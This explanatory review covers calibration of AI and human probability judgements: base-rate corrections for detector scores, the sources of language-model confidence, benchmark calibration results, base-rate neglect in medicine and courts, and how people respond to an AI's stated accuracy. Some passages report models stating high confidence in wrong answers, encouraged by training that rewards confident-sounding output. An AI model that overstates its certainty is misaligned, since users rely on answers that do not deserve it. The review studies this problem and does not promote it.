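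The base odds are the base rate divided by one minus the base rate. *Shift Happens* (2021) gives the equivalent rule for a system that chooses among several categories. The rule multiplies each category's probability by its new share divided by its old share, then scales the results to add up to 100 percent. The correction multiplies every case's odds by the same number, so it is another rescaling and doesn't make a weak detector better at telling cases apart.

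The base-rate correction assumes that both real cases and other cases look the same in the two places. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019) gives the example of a disease that becomes more or less common while its symptoms stay the same. If a screening programme finds milder cases than the hospital that supplied the training data, the likelihood ratios will differ, and adjusting for the base rate won't be enough.

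The scores also have to be well calibrated to begin with. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) shows that the correction doesn't change the size of an error in the log odds, but it can make the error in the probability larger or smaller. Suppose a detector gives a probability of 90 percent when it should give 80 percent. Its odds are 9 to 1 instead of 4 to 1, or 2.25 times the correct odds. At a base rate of 1 percent, this modest overstatement makes the corrected probability 8.3 percent instead of 3.9 percent, more than double what it should be.

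Finally, the user needs both base rates. If nobody knows the new base rate, an established method can estimate it from cases without known answers. It starts with a guess, corrects all the scores to match, uses their average as the next guess, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. Alexandari and colleagues found this method hard to beat once they had calibrated the scores.

The old base rate can be just as hard to determine. For an ordinary detector, it is the share of real cases in the training data, but a general-purpose language model may never have had a training set for the task. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) instead estimates an "implicit prior", the base rate that would be consistent with the model's probabilities. In its simulations, the correction became less accurate as calibration worsened, but it still came much closer to the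 true base rate than no correction did.

### Where a language model's confidence comes from

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it calculates a probability for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the token "B" can serve as the model's confidence in answer B. This doesn't work for open questions, where "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer in different tokens. For these, researchers can ask the question many times and count how often the answers agree in meaning. They can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, which is often the only option with a commercial model.

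Models that have only learned to predict text, called base models, are often well calibrated. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) ran more than 650 experiments on trivia and mathematics questions. They sampled 50 answers to each question and used the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. Nearly all base models, including small ones, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence.

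Nakkiran and colleagues explain this by the way base models learn. Suppose a model assigns 70 percent probability to its most likely answer on questions where that answer is right only 60 percent of the time. It could predict its training text better by moving some probability to other answers, and training tends to make such easy improvements. The explanation, which they have proved only in part, applies only if the model can predict the spread of its answers before it starts to write. A model usually can't do this if it has to work through a long calculation first. As they expected, base models that reasoned step by step on mathematics were poorly calibrated. These models were underconfident, because the most common answer was often right even when it had only a modest lead over the others.

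Developers then train base models further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer, which tends to make the models overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model. The base version and a version trained to imitate good answers were better calibrated than a version also trained on preferences between answers. One likely cause is the way answers are scored. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites evidence that the reward models used in this training often score confident answers higher, whether or not they are correct. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a model's score but can't lower it.

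Training that rewards only correct final answers has a similar effect. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that this training raised the probabilities a small Llama model gave to both its right and wrong answers, and narrowed the gap between them. If the two groups' probabilities also overlap more as a result, the model's discrimination, or ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, gets worse, and rescaling cannot fix that.

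When a model reasons before answering, the probability of its final token gives very little information about whether the answer is right. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning for the opposite conclusion. The model switched its answer and still gave the new one a probability of almost 1. The probability measured how clearly the reasoning pointed to an answer, not whether the reasoning was sound.

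It is less clear whether a percentage stated in words is any better. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* cites research from 2023 in which stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities in instruction-trained models. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, found the reverse for Llama 3, now an old model. It got little more than a third of expert-level physics questions right, and its expected calibration error on them was 47 points for stated confidence and about 26 for token probabilities. The error for stated confidence fell to 17 points when they asked the model, separately from answering, how many of ten questions it could get right. The wording of the request can evidently matter as much as whether the figure comes from the model's statement or its token probabilities.

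Developers can also train stated confidence directly. *CALIBER* (2026) describes a method that adds a Brier score to the usual reward for a correct answer, so that the average reward is highest when the model states its true chance of being right. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that after calibration training, most of a model's remaining errors came with low stated confidence, and its reasoning was no less accurate than before.

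*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that the trained figures still tend to bunch together, which makes them less useful for telling answers apart. An extra round of training beforehand, with targets based partly on how often the model gets each question right, reduced the bunching. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) also found that a model stated different levels of confidence in answers that meant the same thing.

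### How well calibrated recent models are

Guo and colleagues documented overconfidence in neural networks in 2017, before today's chatbots. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study, compared the stated confidence of 11 language models with their accuracy. Across six sets of questions, stated confidence averaged 88 percent and accuracy averaged 79 percent. The models were overconfident on difficult logic puzzles, but nearly all were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension.

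People show the same pattern, and it needs no special explanation. If harder questions cut a model's accuracy from 95 to 50 percent but its confidence only from 90 to 75 percent, the model will be underconfident on the easy set and overconfident on the hard one. A calibration figure from one set of questions is therefore a poor guide to calibration on a harder set. This is similar to the problem of a changed base rate, because the base rate here is the share of questions the model gets right.

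Michael and colleagues varied difficulty without changing the subject by giving models a person's sex and minimum age and asking them to guess the age at death. The models also stated the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The true chance comes from US life tables. For guesses within one year, the stated chance averaged 34 percent, while the true chance was under 10 percent. Models that reason before answering were much better calibrated over the whole test, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of about 4 points, against 15 for the others.

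Newer models show similar contrasts. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked several to read values off charts:

| Model | Average stated confidence | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 97.9% | 97.1% |
| Fable 5 | 89.3% | 97.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.8% | 84.3% |

GPT-5.6-sol looks almost perfectly calibrated here, but so would any model that gave 98 percent confidence for nearly every answer on an easy test. GPT-5.6-sol's accuracy fell to 83 percent on harder questions about a folder of financial documents, and to 79 percent when the folder also held irrelevant files. Sánchez reports that in this part of the study, the models' stated confidence was the same whether their answers were right or wrong. The study had only 41 of these harder questions, and Sánchez warns that some of the findings depend on how the grading program treated the answers.

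*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) tested models on mathematical proofs and found expected calibration errors (ECEs) of 12 or 13 points for the three best-calibrated models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. The largest gaps between stated confidence and accuracy were mostly at high confidence, where users are least likely to check the answer. Good calibration did not always accompany good performance. Gemini 3 performed second best but had an ECE of 27 points, while the better-calibrated Claude Opus 4.5 got only 41 percent right.

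On Humanity's Last Exam, calibration has improved since early 2025 but remains poor. The leading model on the Scale Labs table now gets 54.8 percent of questions right and has a calibration error of 39 points. The runner-up gets 46.5 percent right and has an error of 20 points. This measure squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them, so large gaps count for more than they do in the ECE. For someone deciding which answers to check, the runner-up's better-calibrated confidence figures may well be more useful than the leader's extra eight points of accuracy.

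### The cost of withholding doubtful answers

A developer could try to get rid of errors by having the model decline to answer whenever its confidence is low. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) argues that this would sacrifice many correct answers even with excellent calibration. The researchers simulated 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong, with confidence scores modelled on published results. Wrong answers tended to have lower scores, but the scores of right and wrong answers overlapped a good deal (AUC 0.71). The researchers then rescaled the scores until they were almost perfectly calibrated. To cut errors from 25 percent of all questions to 5 percent, the simulated model still had to discard 52 percent of its correct answers.

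Out of every 100 questions, the model would go from 75 right answers and 25 wrong ones to 36 right, 5 wrong and 59 unanswered. About 12 percent of its remaining answers would be wrong. With the score distributions in the paper's appendix, reducing that share to 5 percent would mean discarding about 97 percent of the correct answers. The 97 percent figure depends on the extreme end of invented scores, so only its rough size is meaningful.

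With better discrimination, the same cut in errors would lose fewer correct answers. Yona and colleagues found that published AUCs for factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. At an AUC of 0.85, the loss would still be about 28 percent of the correct answers, and it would fall below 5 percent only at 0.95 or more.

The simulation shows what follows from a given AUC, but it cannot show that models will stay at that level. Yona and colleagues conjecture that they will, and some of the AUCs they cite come from GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini, which newer models have surpassed. They discuss the opposing view that models contain more information about which answers are true than current methods can extract. Their argument covers only factual questions that a model answers without looking anything up.

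Developers face this trade-off in practice. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 declines to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5. It gives more correct answers but also more incorrect ones, and its net score is slightly lower.

Yona and colleagues would rather have models give doubtful answers, worded as doubtful, than withhold them. By their measure, a model is unsure of an answer if it often gives conflicting answers when asked again, and its wording should reflect that. Developers can check this without knowing the right answer. Current models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 means that the wording is unrelated to the model's consistency. In tests of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic likewise found a surprising number of cases where the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Matching the wording to the model's consistency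 would help only if users heed the hedges, and a model that gives the same wrong answer every time could still sound certain and meet this standard.

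## Why do people, doctors included, misjudge test results?

Most doctors greatly overestimate the chance that someone who tests positive for a rare disease has it. Since the 1970s, psychologists have found students making similar mistakes in questions about strangers' occupations, taxis and criminal suspects. They call the mistake base-rate neglect, because people answer as if they had forgotten the base rate, which is how often something occurs in the first place. Psychologists disagree about its cause, and some doubt that it is as common as the famous experiments suggest.

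### Doctors and positive results

In 1978, Casscells and colleagues gave staff and fourth-year students at Harvard Medical School a question about a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test with a false positive rate of 5 percent. They asked how likely a person who tested positive was to have the disease, if the doctor knew nothing about their symptoms. Among 1,000 people, a test that never misses a case will produce one true positive and about 50 false ones, so the answer is about 2 percent. According to Cosmides and Tooby (1996), who later reran the experiment, 18 percent of the Harvard group gave that answer and 45 percent said 95 percent.

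In 2014, Manrai and colleagues asked 61 doctors, hospital staff and students the same question. Science News' *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math* reports that 14 got it right, including 6 of the 25 attending (senior) physicians. The most common answer, given by 27 people, was again 95 percent, according to the summary that Greenspun (2015) quotes in *Medicine's Uncomfortable Relationship With Math*.

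The question omits the test's sensitivity, so 2 percent is right only if the test catches every case. The omission doesn't justify an answer of 95 percent, because the right answer would be even lower if the test missed some cases. In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (2021), Morgan, Pineles and colleagues surveyed 553 US doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants and told them that the test had 100 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity, but the median answer was still 95 percent.

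Eddy (1982) found a similar error with mammograms. In the version of the problem that *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case* adapts from Eddy, 1 percent of the women screened have breast cancer. The mammogram is positive for 80 percent of women with cancer and 9.6 percent of women without it. Of 1,000 women, 8 with cancer and about 95 without it will test positive, so a woman who tests positive has a 7.8 percent chance of having cancer. *Explaining computation of predictive values* reports that 95 out of 100 physicians put the chance at 70 to 80 percent.

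### Tom W., the engineers and the taxi

Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, had already found people ignoring base rates when they judged strangers. They described a graduate student, Tom W., as intelligent and orderly but uncreative, fond of corny puns and uninterested in other people. The description supposedly came from a psychologist, based on personality tests Tom took at school. One group, 114 psychology graduate students, ranked nine subjects by how likely Tom was to be studying each. A second group ranked the subjects by how closely Tom resembled their typical students, and a third estimated how many students each subject had.

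The likelihood rankings almost exactly matched the resemblance rankings, with a correlation of 0.97. Their correlation with the estimated size of each subject was −0.65. More than 95 percent of the psychology students thought Tom was more likely to study computer science than humanities or education, although the third group estimated that humanities and education had about three times as many students. The psychology students made these judgments even though they expected predictions from such personality tests to pick the right subject only 23 percent of the time.

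In another experiment, two groups of about 85 people read the same short descriptions of men, supposedly drawn at random from a pool of 100, and estimated the chance that each man was an engineer. One group believed the pool contained 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and the other believed the reverse. By Bayes' rule, the second group's odds should have been 5.4 times the first group's, so if the first group gave a man a 50 percent chance, the second should have given him about 84 percent. On average, the first group answered 50 percent and the second 55 percent.

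Kahneman and Tversky wrote one of the descriptions, of an able and well-liked man called Dick, to give no clue to his profession. The right answers for Dick were therefore 30 and 70 percent, but the median answer in both groups was 50 percent. When people had no description, they correctly answered 30 and 70 percent, so they knew how to use the base rate but ignored it when given a worthless description.

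In Kahneman and Tversky's taxi problem, a cab causes a hit-and-run accident at night in a city where 85 percent of the cabs are green and 15 percent are blue. A witness says the cab was blue, and tests show that the witness identifies either colour correctly 80 percent of the time. The odds that it was blue start at 15 to 85. The witness's report has a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises the odds to 60 to 85, or a 41 percent chance. According to Futility Closet's *The Taxicab Problem* (2019), most people put the chance above 50 percent, and some above 80, even though the problem supplies all the numbers.

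### Resemblance or reversal

Kahneman and Tversky proposed that people judge how likely something is by how well it matches a stereotype, which they called representativeness. This fits Tom W. very well but not the Harvard question, which contains no description that could match a stereotype. As Cosmides and Tooby note, Tversky and Kahneman themselves accepted that resemblance could not explain those answers.

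Another explanation is that people reverse a probability. They know how often the test is positive when a patient has the disease, and treat that figure as the chance of disease when the test is positive. *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* cites research in which clinicians often confused precision with sensitivity and gave the right answer only 10 percent of the time. The common wrong answers in the three numerical problems are close to what a reversal would produce:

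| Problem | Figure in the question | The same figure reversed | Correct figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammogram | 80% of women with cancer test positive | 80% of women who test positive have cancer | 7.8% |
| Taxi | The witness calls 80% of blue cabs blue | 80% of cabs the witness calls blue are blue | 41% |
| Harvard question | 5% of healthy people test positive | 5% of people who test positive are healthy | 98% |

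In the Harvard question, people seem to have mistaken the false positive rate, which is the share of healthy people who test positive, for the share of positive results that are wrong. Anyone who had confused precision with sensitivity in the version used by Morgan and colleagues would have answered 100 percent, but the median answer was 95. The same practitioners gave a median 5 percent chance of disease after a negative result, although the correct answer for a test with 100 percent sensitivity is zero. Some may have reasoned that because 95 percent of healthy people test negative, 95 percent of people who test negative are healthy. Others may have taken "95 percent" as the chance that any result is right. Both mistakes lead to the same answers, so the survey results don't show which one people made.

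### A second base rate

Reversing a probability correctly takes two steps, and Shavit (2026), in *Two base rates, two weights*, argues that people can go wrong at either one. For a medical test, the calculation is:

precision = sensitivity × base rate of the disease ÷ share of all people who test positive

The chance that a woman with a positive mammogram has cancer is 0.80 × 0.01 ÷ 0.103, or 7.8 percent. Someone who skips both the multiplication and the division gets 80 percent. Someone who multiplies but forgets to divide gets 0.8 percent, the share of all women who have cancer and test positive. Base-rate neglect usually means failing to allow for how common the disease is, but Shavit's second kind means failing to allow for how common a positive result is.

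Shavit's model allows for people who take each step only partly:

judged chance = sensitivity × (base rate)ᵃ ÷ (share testing positive)ᵇ

The answer is correct if both a and b are 1, and a simple reversal if both are 0.

The evidence for the second kind comes from experiments in which participants learn from repeated examples. People tend to judge a common signal a better predictor than a rare one, even if both are equally reliable. Suppose one alarm goes off 24 times and is right 18 times, while another goes off 8 times and is right 6 times. Both are right 75 percent of the time, but someone who counts only the successes will trust the first one more.

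Some of the students Cosmides and Tooby tested may have left out the division. The researchers reworded the Harvard question to ask how many of the people who test positive have the disease, and 28 percent of one group answered 1 in 1,000. Cosmides and Tooby suspected that these students had misread the question as asking how many people test positive and have the disease. The students could also have copied the base rate from the question, since the two figures are the same when a test catches every case.

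Shavit has designed an experiment to test whether the two errors vary separately, but nobody has run it yet. Other theories of learning can also explain why common signals seem more reliable. For now, the model is useful for classifying mistakes, but there is no direct evidence that people's minds use two separate weights.

### The form of the question

Gigerenzer (1991) criticised the conclusion that people reason poorly about probability. He argued that the experiments present the problems in an unnatural form, because they ask for the probability of a single event, while people learn from events they can count. In support of this view, Cosmides and Tooby found that 12 percent of Stanford students solved the original Harvard question, but 56 percent solved the first version that used counts of people.

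The original wording also doesn't explain what a false positive rate is. Cosmides and Tooby found that clarifying the wording without switching to counts did not improve answers as much, so confusion over the term can't be the whole explanation. They think humans evolved to reason with counts. A hunter who remembers 5 successes in the last 20 hunts knows more than one who remembers "25 percent", because the count shows how many hunts the figure is based on. But counts also make the arithmetic easier, which could explain much of the improvement.

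*Presentation and Content* (Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank, 1988) raised a related objection to the engineer problem. The mix of engineers and lawyers matters only if the descriptions are a random sample, and Kahneman and Tversky had merely told people that they were. When people saw the random draw, their answers came closer to Bayes' rule.

### Starting from the wrong base rate

Format can't explain every error, because doctors also go wrong when they supply the numbers themselves. Morgan and colleagues described a 45-year-old woman with no symptoms of breast cancer and no special risk factors. They asked for the chance that she had cancer before a mammogram and after each possible result:

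| | Median estimate | Range supported by evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before the mammogram | 5% | 0.2–0.3% |
| After a positive result | 50% | 3–9% |
| After a negative result | 5% | under 0.05% |

Going from 5 to 50 percent implies a likelihood ratio of 19, which is within the range of 13 to 33 that the evidence supports. The typical answer after a positive result is therefore about what Bayes' rule gives if you start by assuming that 5 percent of such women have cancer. Many practitioners also overrated a positive mammogram, since the median of their individual ratios was 44, and they gave a negative result almost no weight. But Morgan and colleagues attribute most of the overestimation, across four clinical scenarios, to the practitioners' starting estimates.

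A later survey of 414 family physicians in Istanbul, *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, found the same pattern. Their median estimate of the probability of breast cancer before any test was 10 percent, while the evidence supported 0.2 percent. These doctors had a base rate in mind, but it was far too high, so a reminder to consider base rates would not help them unless it included the right figure.

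The practitioners also overestimated how strongly a positive exercise stress test indicates heart disease. Their answers implied a likelihood ratio of 21, when the evidence supported 2 to 2.7. Some medical advisers don't know that false positives occur at all. *Explaining computation of predictive values* cites a study in which most AIDS counsellors assured low-risk clients that false positives never happen.

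### When people use base rates, and when they should not

In 1996, the psychologist Jonathan Koehler argued that people often do use base rates and sometimes have good reason to discount them. Kahneman and Tversky's results partly support the first claim. People used the base rate correctly when they had no description, and even when they had one, the five-point difference between the two groups was small but statistically significant.

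Cosmides and Tooby describe stronger evidence from McCauley and Stitt (1978), who asked people with no statistical training about national stereotypes. The questions included what share of Germans are efficient, what share of the world's people are efficient, and what share of efficient people are German. McCauley and Stitt used Bayes' rule to calculate each person's answer to the first question from their other answers. The calculated figures correlated closely with people's direct answers (0.91).

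The taxi problem illustrates Koehler's second claim. 1cademy's *The Green and Blue cab example of causes trump statistics* describes a version in which the two companies run equal numbers of cabs, but green cabs are involved in 85 percent of accidents. People's answers to this version are close to 41 percent. The arithmetic is the same, but the base rate now clearly describes accidents. In the original version, a juror could reasonably doubt that a company with 85 percent of the cabs also has 85 percent of the hit-and-run accidents at night.

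Doctors can make a similar argument, since they rarely test people chosen at random, and the Harvard question leaves out why the person was tested. But this can't justify an answer of 95 percent. The test has a likelihood ratio of at most 20, so a doctor could reach 95 percent only by assuming that nearly half of the people tested had the disease, while the question gives a prevalence of 1 in 1,000.

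### The same mistake in court

Lawyers call one form of the reversal the prosecutor's fallacy, which is mistaking the chance that an innocent person would match the evidence for the chance that a person who matches is innocent. Thompson and Schumann (1987) recount in *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials* that an experienced prosecutor made this mistake in conversation with one of them. The prosecutor reasoned that if a suspect shares the criminal's blood type and 10 percent of people have that type, the suspect is 90 percent likely to be guilty.

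Suppose a face recognition system always matches a robber to a security photo and wrongly matches 1 innocent person in 10,000. A prosecutor might wrongly say that a man it matches is 99.99 percent likely to be the robber. If police searched a city of a million people, the system would match about 100 innocent people as well as the robber. With no other evidence, the man is only about 1 percent likely to be the robber. If police instead knew that the robber was one of 20 people in a locked building, all equally suspect, a match would make the man 99.8 percent likely to be the robber. The system is equally accurate in both cases, but the odds before the match are 1 to 999,999 in the city and 1 to 19 in the building.

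Thompson and Schumann also describe a defence attorney's fallacy, the mistake of dismissing a match because many other people would match too. In the city search, the match raises the chance of guilt from one in a million to about one in a hundred, so it is strong evidence, though not nearly enough for a conviction.

Thompson and Schumann gave 144 students an account of a robbery in which a hair in the robber's mask matched the suspect's. Half of the students read that the suspect would have only a 2 percent chance of matching if innocent, and 22 percent of that group put the probability of guilt at exactly 98 percent. The others read that 2 percent of people would match, or about 20,000 in a city of a million, and only 4 percent of them answered 98 percent.

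On average, though, the students gave the match too little weight. Their mean estimate of the probability of guilt rose from 25 to 63 percent when they learned about the hair, but applying Bayes' rule to each student's starting estimate gives an average of 93 percent. In a second experiment, a detective thought a suspect 10 percent likely to be guilty, then learned that he had the killer's blood type, which 1 person in 100 has. That should have raised the figure to 92 percent, but the students' average answer was 28 percent. More than two-thirds of them accepted a defence argument that the match had little relevance because about 2,000 people in the city shared the blood type.

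These students read short summaries and did not deliberate as a jury would. Their answers still show that people don't always overrate new evidence, though the medical experiments might suggest they do. People can treat a match as nearly conclusive or ignore it, depending on the wording and the arguments they hear.

### Eighty percent of what?

Both descriptions of the hair evidence gave a figure of 2 percent, but only the second made clear that it was 2 percent of people. A percentage is always a share of some group, which statisticians call its reference class, and many statements of probability don't name the group.

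A "30 percent chance of rain tomorrow" means that it rains on 30 percent of the days with that forecast, but the forecast doesn't mention days. In the study by Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues, people in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin and Milan rated this meaning the least appropriate, below rain for 30 percent of the time or over 30 percent of the area. Both of the meanings they preferred imply that it is certain to rain somewhere tomorrow. New York was the only city where most people chose the correct meaning. New Yorkers had heard such forecasts for decades, which may be why they did better, but the cities differed in other ways too.

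A false positive rate of 5 percent can cause the same confusion. It is the share of healthy people who test positive, and a doctor who mistakes it for the share of positive results that are wrong will answer 95 percent to the Harvard question. "80 percent accurate" is just as unclear for an AI detector. It could mean the share of all cases the detector classified correctly, the share of real cases it caught, or the share of its flags that were right. For someone whose essay or payment has been flagged, only the last figure shows how likely the flag is to be right.

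## How do people act on an AI's stated accuracy or confidence?

People who hear that an AI is usually right tend to give its advice less weight than its accuracy warrants. They can still follow it into mistakes they would have avoided alone, because an overall accuracy figure doesn't show which answers are wrong. A confidence level for each answer can help identify the wrong ones, but people tend to trust confident answers even when the confidence is misplaced. The experiments behind these findings measured how far people follow an AI. They barely tested whether people also mistake its accuracy for the chance that a flag is right.

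### The weight people give to a stated accuracy

Kamada, Wang and Yuizono (2026) studied how samples of 91 and 20 people value an AI's stated accuracy. Participants undervalued high figures and overvalued low ones, which would mean they rely too little on a good system and too much on a poor one.

The researchers described this pattern with a probability weighting curve, which psychologists first used to explain how people choose between gambles. The curve converts a stated probability p into a weight w(p), which is how much the probability counts when the person decides. For someone who takes every probability at face value, w(p) equals p and the curve is a straight line. Most people's curves lie above that line at low probabilities and below it at high ones. Tversky and Kahneman proposed a common formula in 1992:

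w(p) = pᶜ ÷ [pᶜ + (1 − p)ᶜ]^(1/c)

If c is 1, the curve is straight, and smaller values bend it more. Tversky and Kahneman estimated c at 0.61 for gambles with money to win, which gives these weights:

| Stated probability | 1% | 10% | 50% | 80% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in the decision | 6% | 19% | 42% | 61% | 71% | 91% |

The curve for AI accuracy may bend more or less than this one. If the two curves were the same, people would treat an AI that is right 90 percent of the time as if it were right about 71 percent of the time.

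The curve of weights describes what people do but can't show why. Someone may disbelieve the figure, or believe it and still be reluctant to depend on a machine. Some discounting is sensible, since developers usually measure accuracy on their own test cases and a system often does worse elsewhere. Samples of 91 and 20 are also small for estimating the curve's shape, especially near 0 and 100 percent, where it bends most.

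People revise their view of a stated accuracy figure once they have watched the system work. Yin and colleagues showed in 2019 that a model's stated accuracy and the accuracy people observe both affect their trust, and that the observed accuracy can change the effect of the stated figure. Serious errors seem to matter most. Manne (2025) reports in *UB study finds framing can boost employee confidence in AI* on experiments at the University at Buffalo in which users forgave small mistakes more readily if they had read that the AI was competent. After a major mistake, trust collapsed however favourable the description had been.

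### "80 percent correct" or "20 percent wrong"

An AI that is right 80 percent of the time is wrong 20 percent of the time, but people may react differently to the two descriptions. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested this with 175 university students, who played doctors diagnosing an invented disease. Each tissue sample contained dark and light cells, and the diagnosis depended on which colour was more common. The students classified 60 samples with an AI's recommendation on the screen, then 25 more without it.

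One group read that 20 percent of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80 percent were correct, and a third saw no figure. The AI was actually a script. It gave the wrong answer for the 10 samples that had 40 percent dark cells and 60 percent light ones, and the right answer for the other 50.

| What the students read | Errors on the 40/60 samples with the AI | Errors on the 40/60 samples after the AI was gone |
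|---|---|---|
| "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| No figure | 29% | 19% |

Vicente and Matute conclude that stressing an AI's errors protects people better than stressing its accuracy. The averages differed by 7 points in that direction, but the margin of error was about 12 points either way, so the difference was not significant. The only significant difference was between students told "20% wrong" and students given no figure, and it appeared only in the second half of the assisted phase. By then the students without a figure had begun to follow the AI more.

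Earlier results conflict on whether the wording of an accuracy figure matters. According to Vicente and Matute, Lacson and colleagues found in 2005 that people used a diagnostic aid differently when they read "80% correct" rather than "20% incorrect". Kim and Song (2020, 2023) compared "80% accuracy", "a 20% error rate" and no information. In the later experiment, 120 people chose items for surviving in a desert with an AI's help. Either figure made people trust the AI less than no figure did, and the two wordings had the same effect. In these studies, the evidence that any figure makes people more careful is stronger than the evidence that its wording matters.

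The students who saw no figure relied on the AI too much, but they estimated its error rate most accurately. At the end, they put it at 22 percent, when the true rate was 17 percent. The "20% wrong" group estimated 27 percent and the "80% correct" group 35 percent. Knowing roughly how often the AI failed was little help, because it was wrong on every sample of one kind and right on all the others.

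#### General warnings

Vicente and Matute also tried a warning without numbers, which said that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. They gave it to half of 198 people recruited online, and moved the AI's errors to samples with 60 percent dark cells. While the AI was on, people who had read the warning made errors on about 17 percent of those samples, compared with about 30 percent for the others.

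The effect almost disappeared when they repeated the test with 243 people, including a group that worked without the AI throughout:

| Group | Errors on the misleading samples with the AI | Errors on the same kind after the AI was gone |
|---|---|---|
| AI, with a warning | 32% | 15% |
| AI, without a warning | 35% | 24% |
| No AI in either phase | 4% | 6% |

People with the AI made about eight times as many errors on these samples as people without it, whether or not they had read the warning. This is the clearest case of over-reliance in these experiments, because anyone could see the right answer by looking at the sample.

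Some of the effect lasted after the AI was removed. The evidence that the warning reduced this after-effect is weak. Vicente and Matute argue that it did, because only the unwarned group did significantly worse than people who had never used the AI, but the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other. Participants in all three experiments were laypeople who spent a few minutes on an invented task with nothing at stake. A radiologist who has worked with a tool for a year might react differently.

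### Confidence in single answers

Unlike an overall accuracy figure, a confidence level for each answer can show which answers to doubt. But most people who use a chatbot never see its numerical confidence, so they have to judge each answer by how it reads. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people can do this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They showed 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, with a language model's answer and usually its explanation, and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was right. They then compared these estimates with the probabilities the model had assigned to its answers.

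The table compares the two by expected calibration error, where lower is better, and by AUC, where higher is better and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error of the model's probabilities | 10.4 points | 15.4 points | 14.1 points |
| Calibration error of people's estimates | 26.4 points | 29.1 points | 16.5 points |
| AUC of the model's probabilities | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
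| AUC of people's estimates | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

The models' probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but people reading the models' ordinary explanations could barely tell them apart. People also overestimated the models' accuracy. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject judged the answers no better than the other participants did.

The choice of questions probably explains part of the overestimate. Steyvers and colleagues picked more hard questions than a normal sample would contain, in order to cover the full range of confidence. GPT-4o mini got 63 percent of the chosen questions right, compared with 85 percent of the larger set they came from. A participant who expected about 85 percent would have been right about the model's usual performance but would have looked overconfident in the experiment. The selection can't explain all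 of the overestimate, because it hardly changed PaLM 2's accuracy (50 percent instead of 51), and people misjudged PaLM 2 the most.

Steyvers and colleagues then varied the explanations for 179 of the participants. The explanations began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and people were more confident when the wording was more certain. Their confidence also rose with the length of the explanation, although the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words, its short ones 34, and the bare statements of certainty about 9.

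Part of the reason may be how the model explains its answers. In the experiment, the model first chose an answer and then had to justify it. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that a model in this position produces whatever text best fits the answer, so its explanation would sound assertive even when it gave the answer a low probability.

When the wording matched the model's own probability, people judged the answers more accurately. Their AUC rose to between 0.65 and 0.69, and their calibration error fell for all three models. These results may slightly overstate the improvement, because Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match and used those same ratings to choose the cut-offs for "sure" and "not sure". The models are also old, and newer ones may explain their answers differently.

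Overestimating a model's accuracy didn't lead these participants to rely on it too much. When they answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, they chose the model's answer 82 percent of the time. With GPT-3.5, they got 51 percent right and the model got 52 percent. When they chose a different answer from the models, they were right 33 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for the models on the same questions. They knew too little to do better, so the matched wording didn't improve their answers either. A warning that an answer is doubtful helps only people who have another answer or the time to look one up.

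#### When the confidence is wrong

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 adults 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants solved each puzzle on their own first, then saw an AI's answer labeled high, medium or low confidence and could change theirs. The AI was again a script. It was right on 10 of the 20 puzzles, or 50 percent, compared with 26 percent for people working alone in a pilot study.

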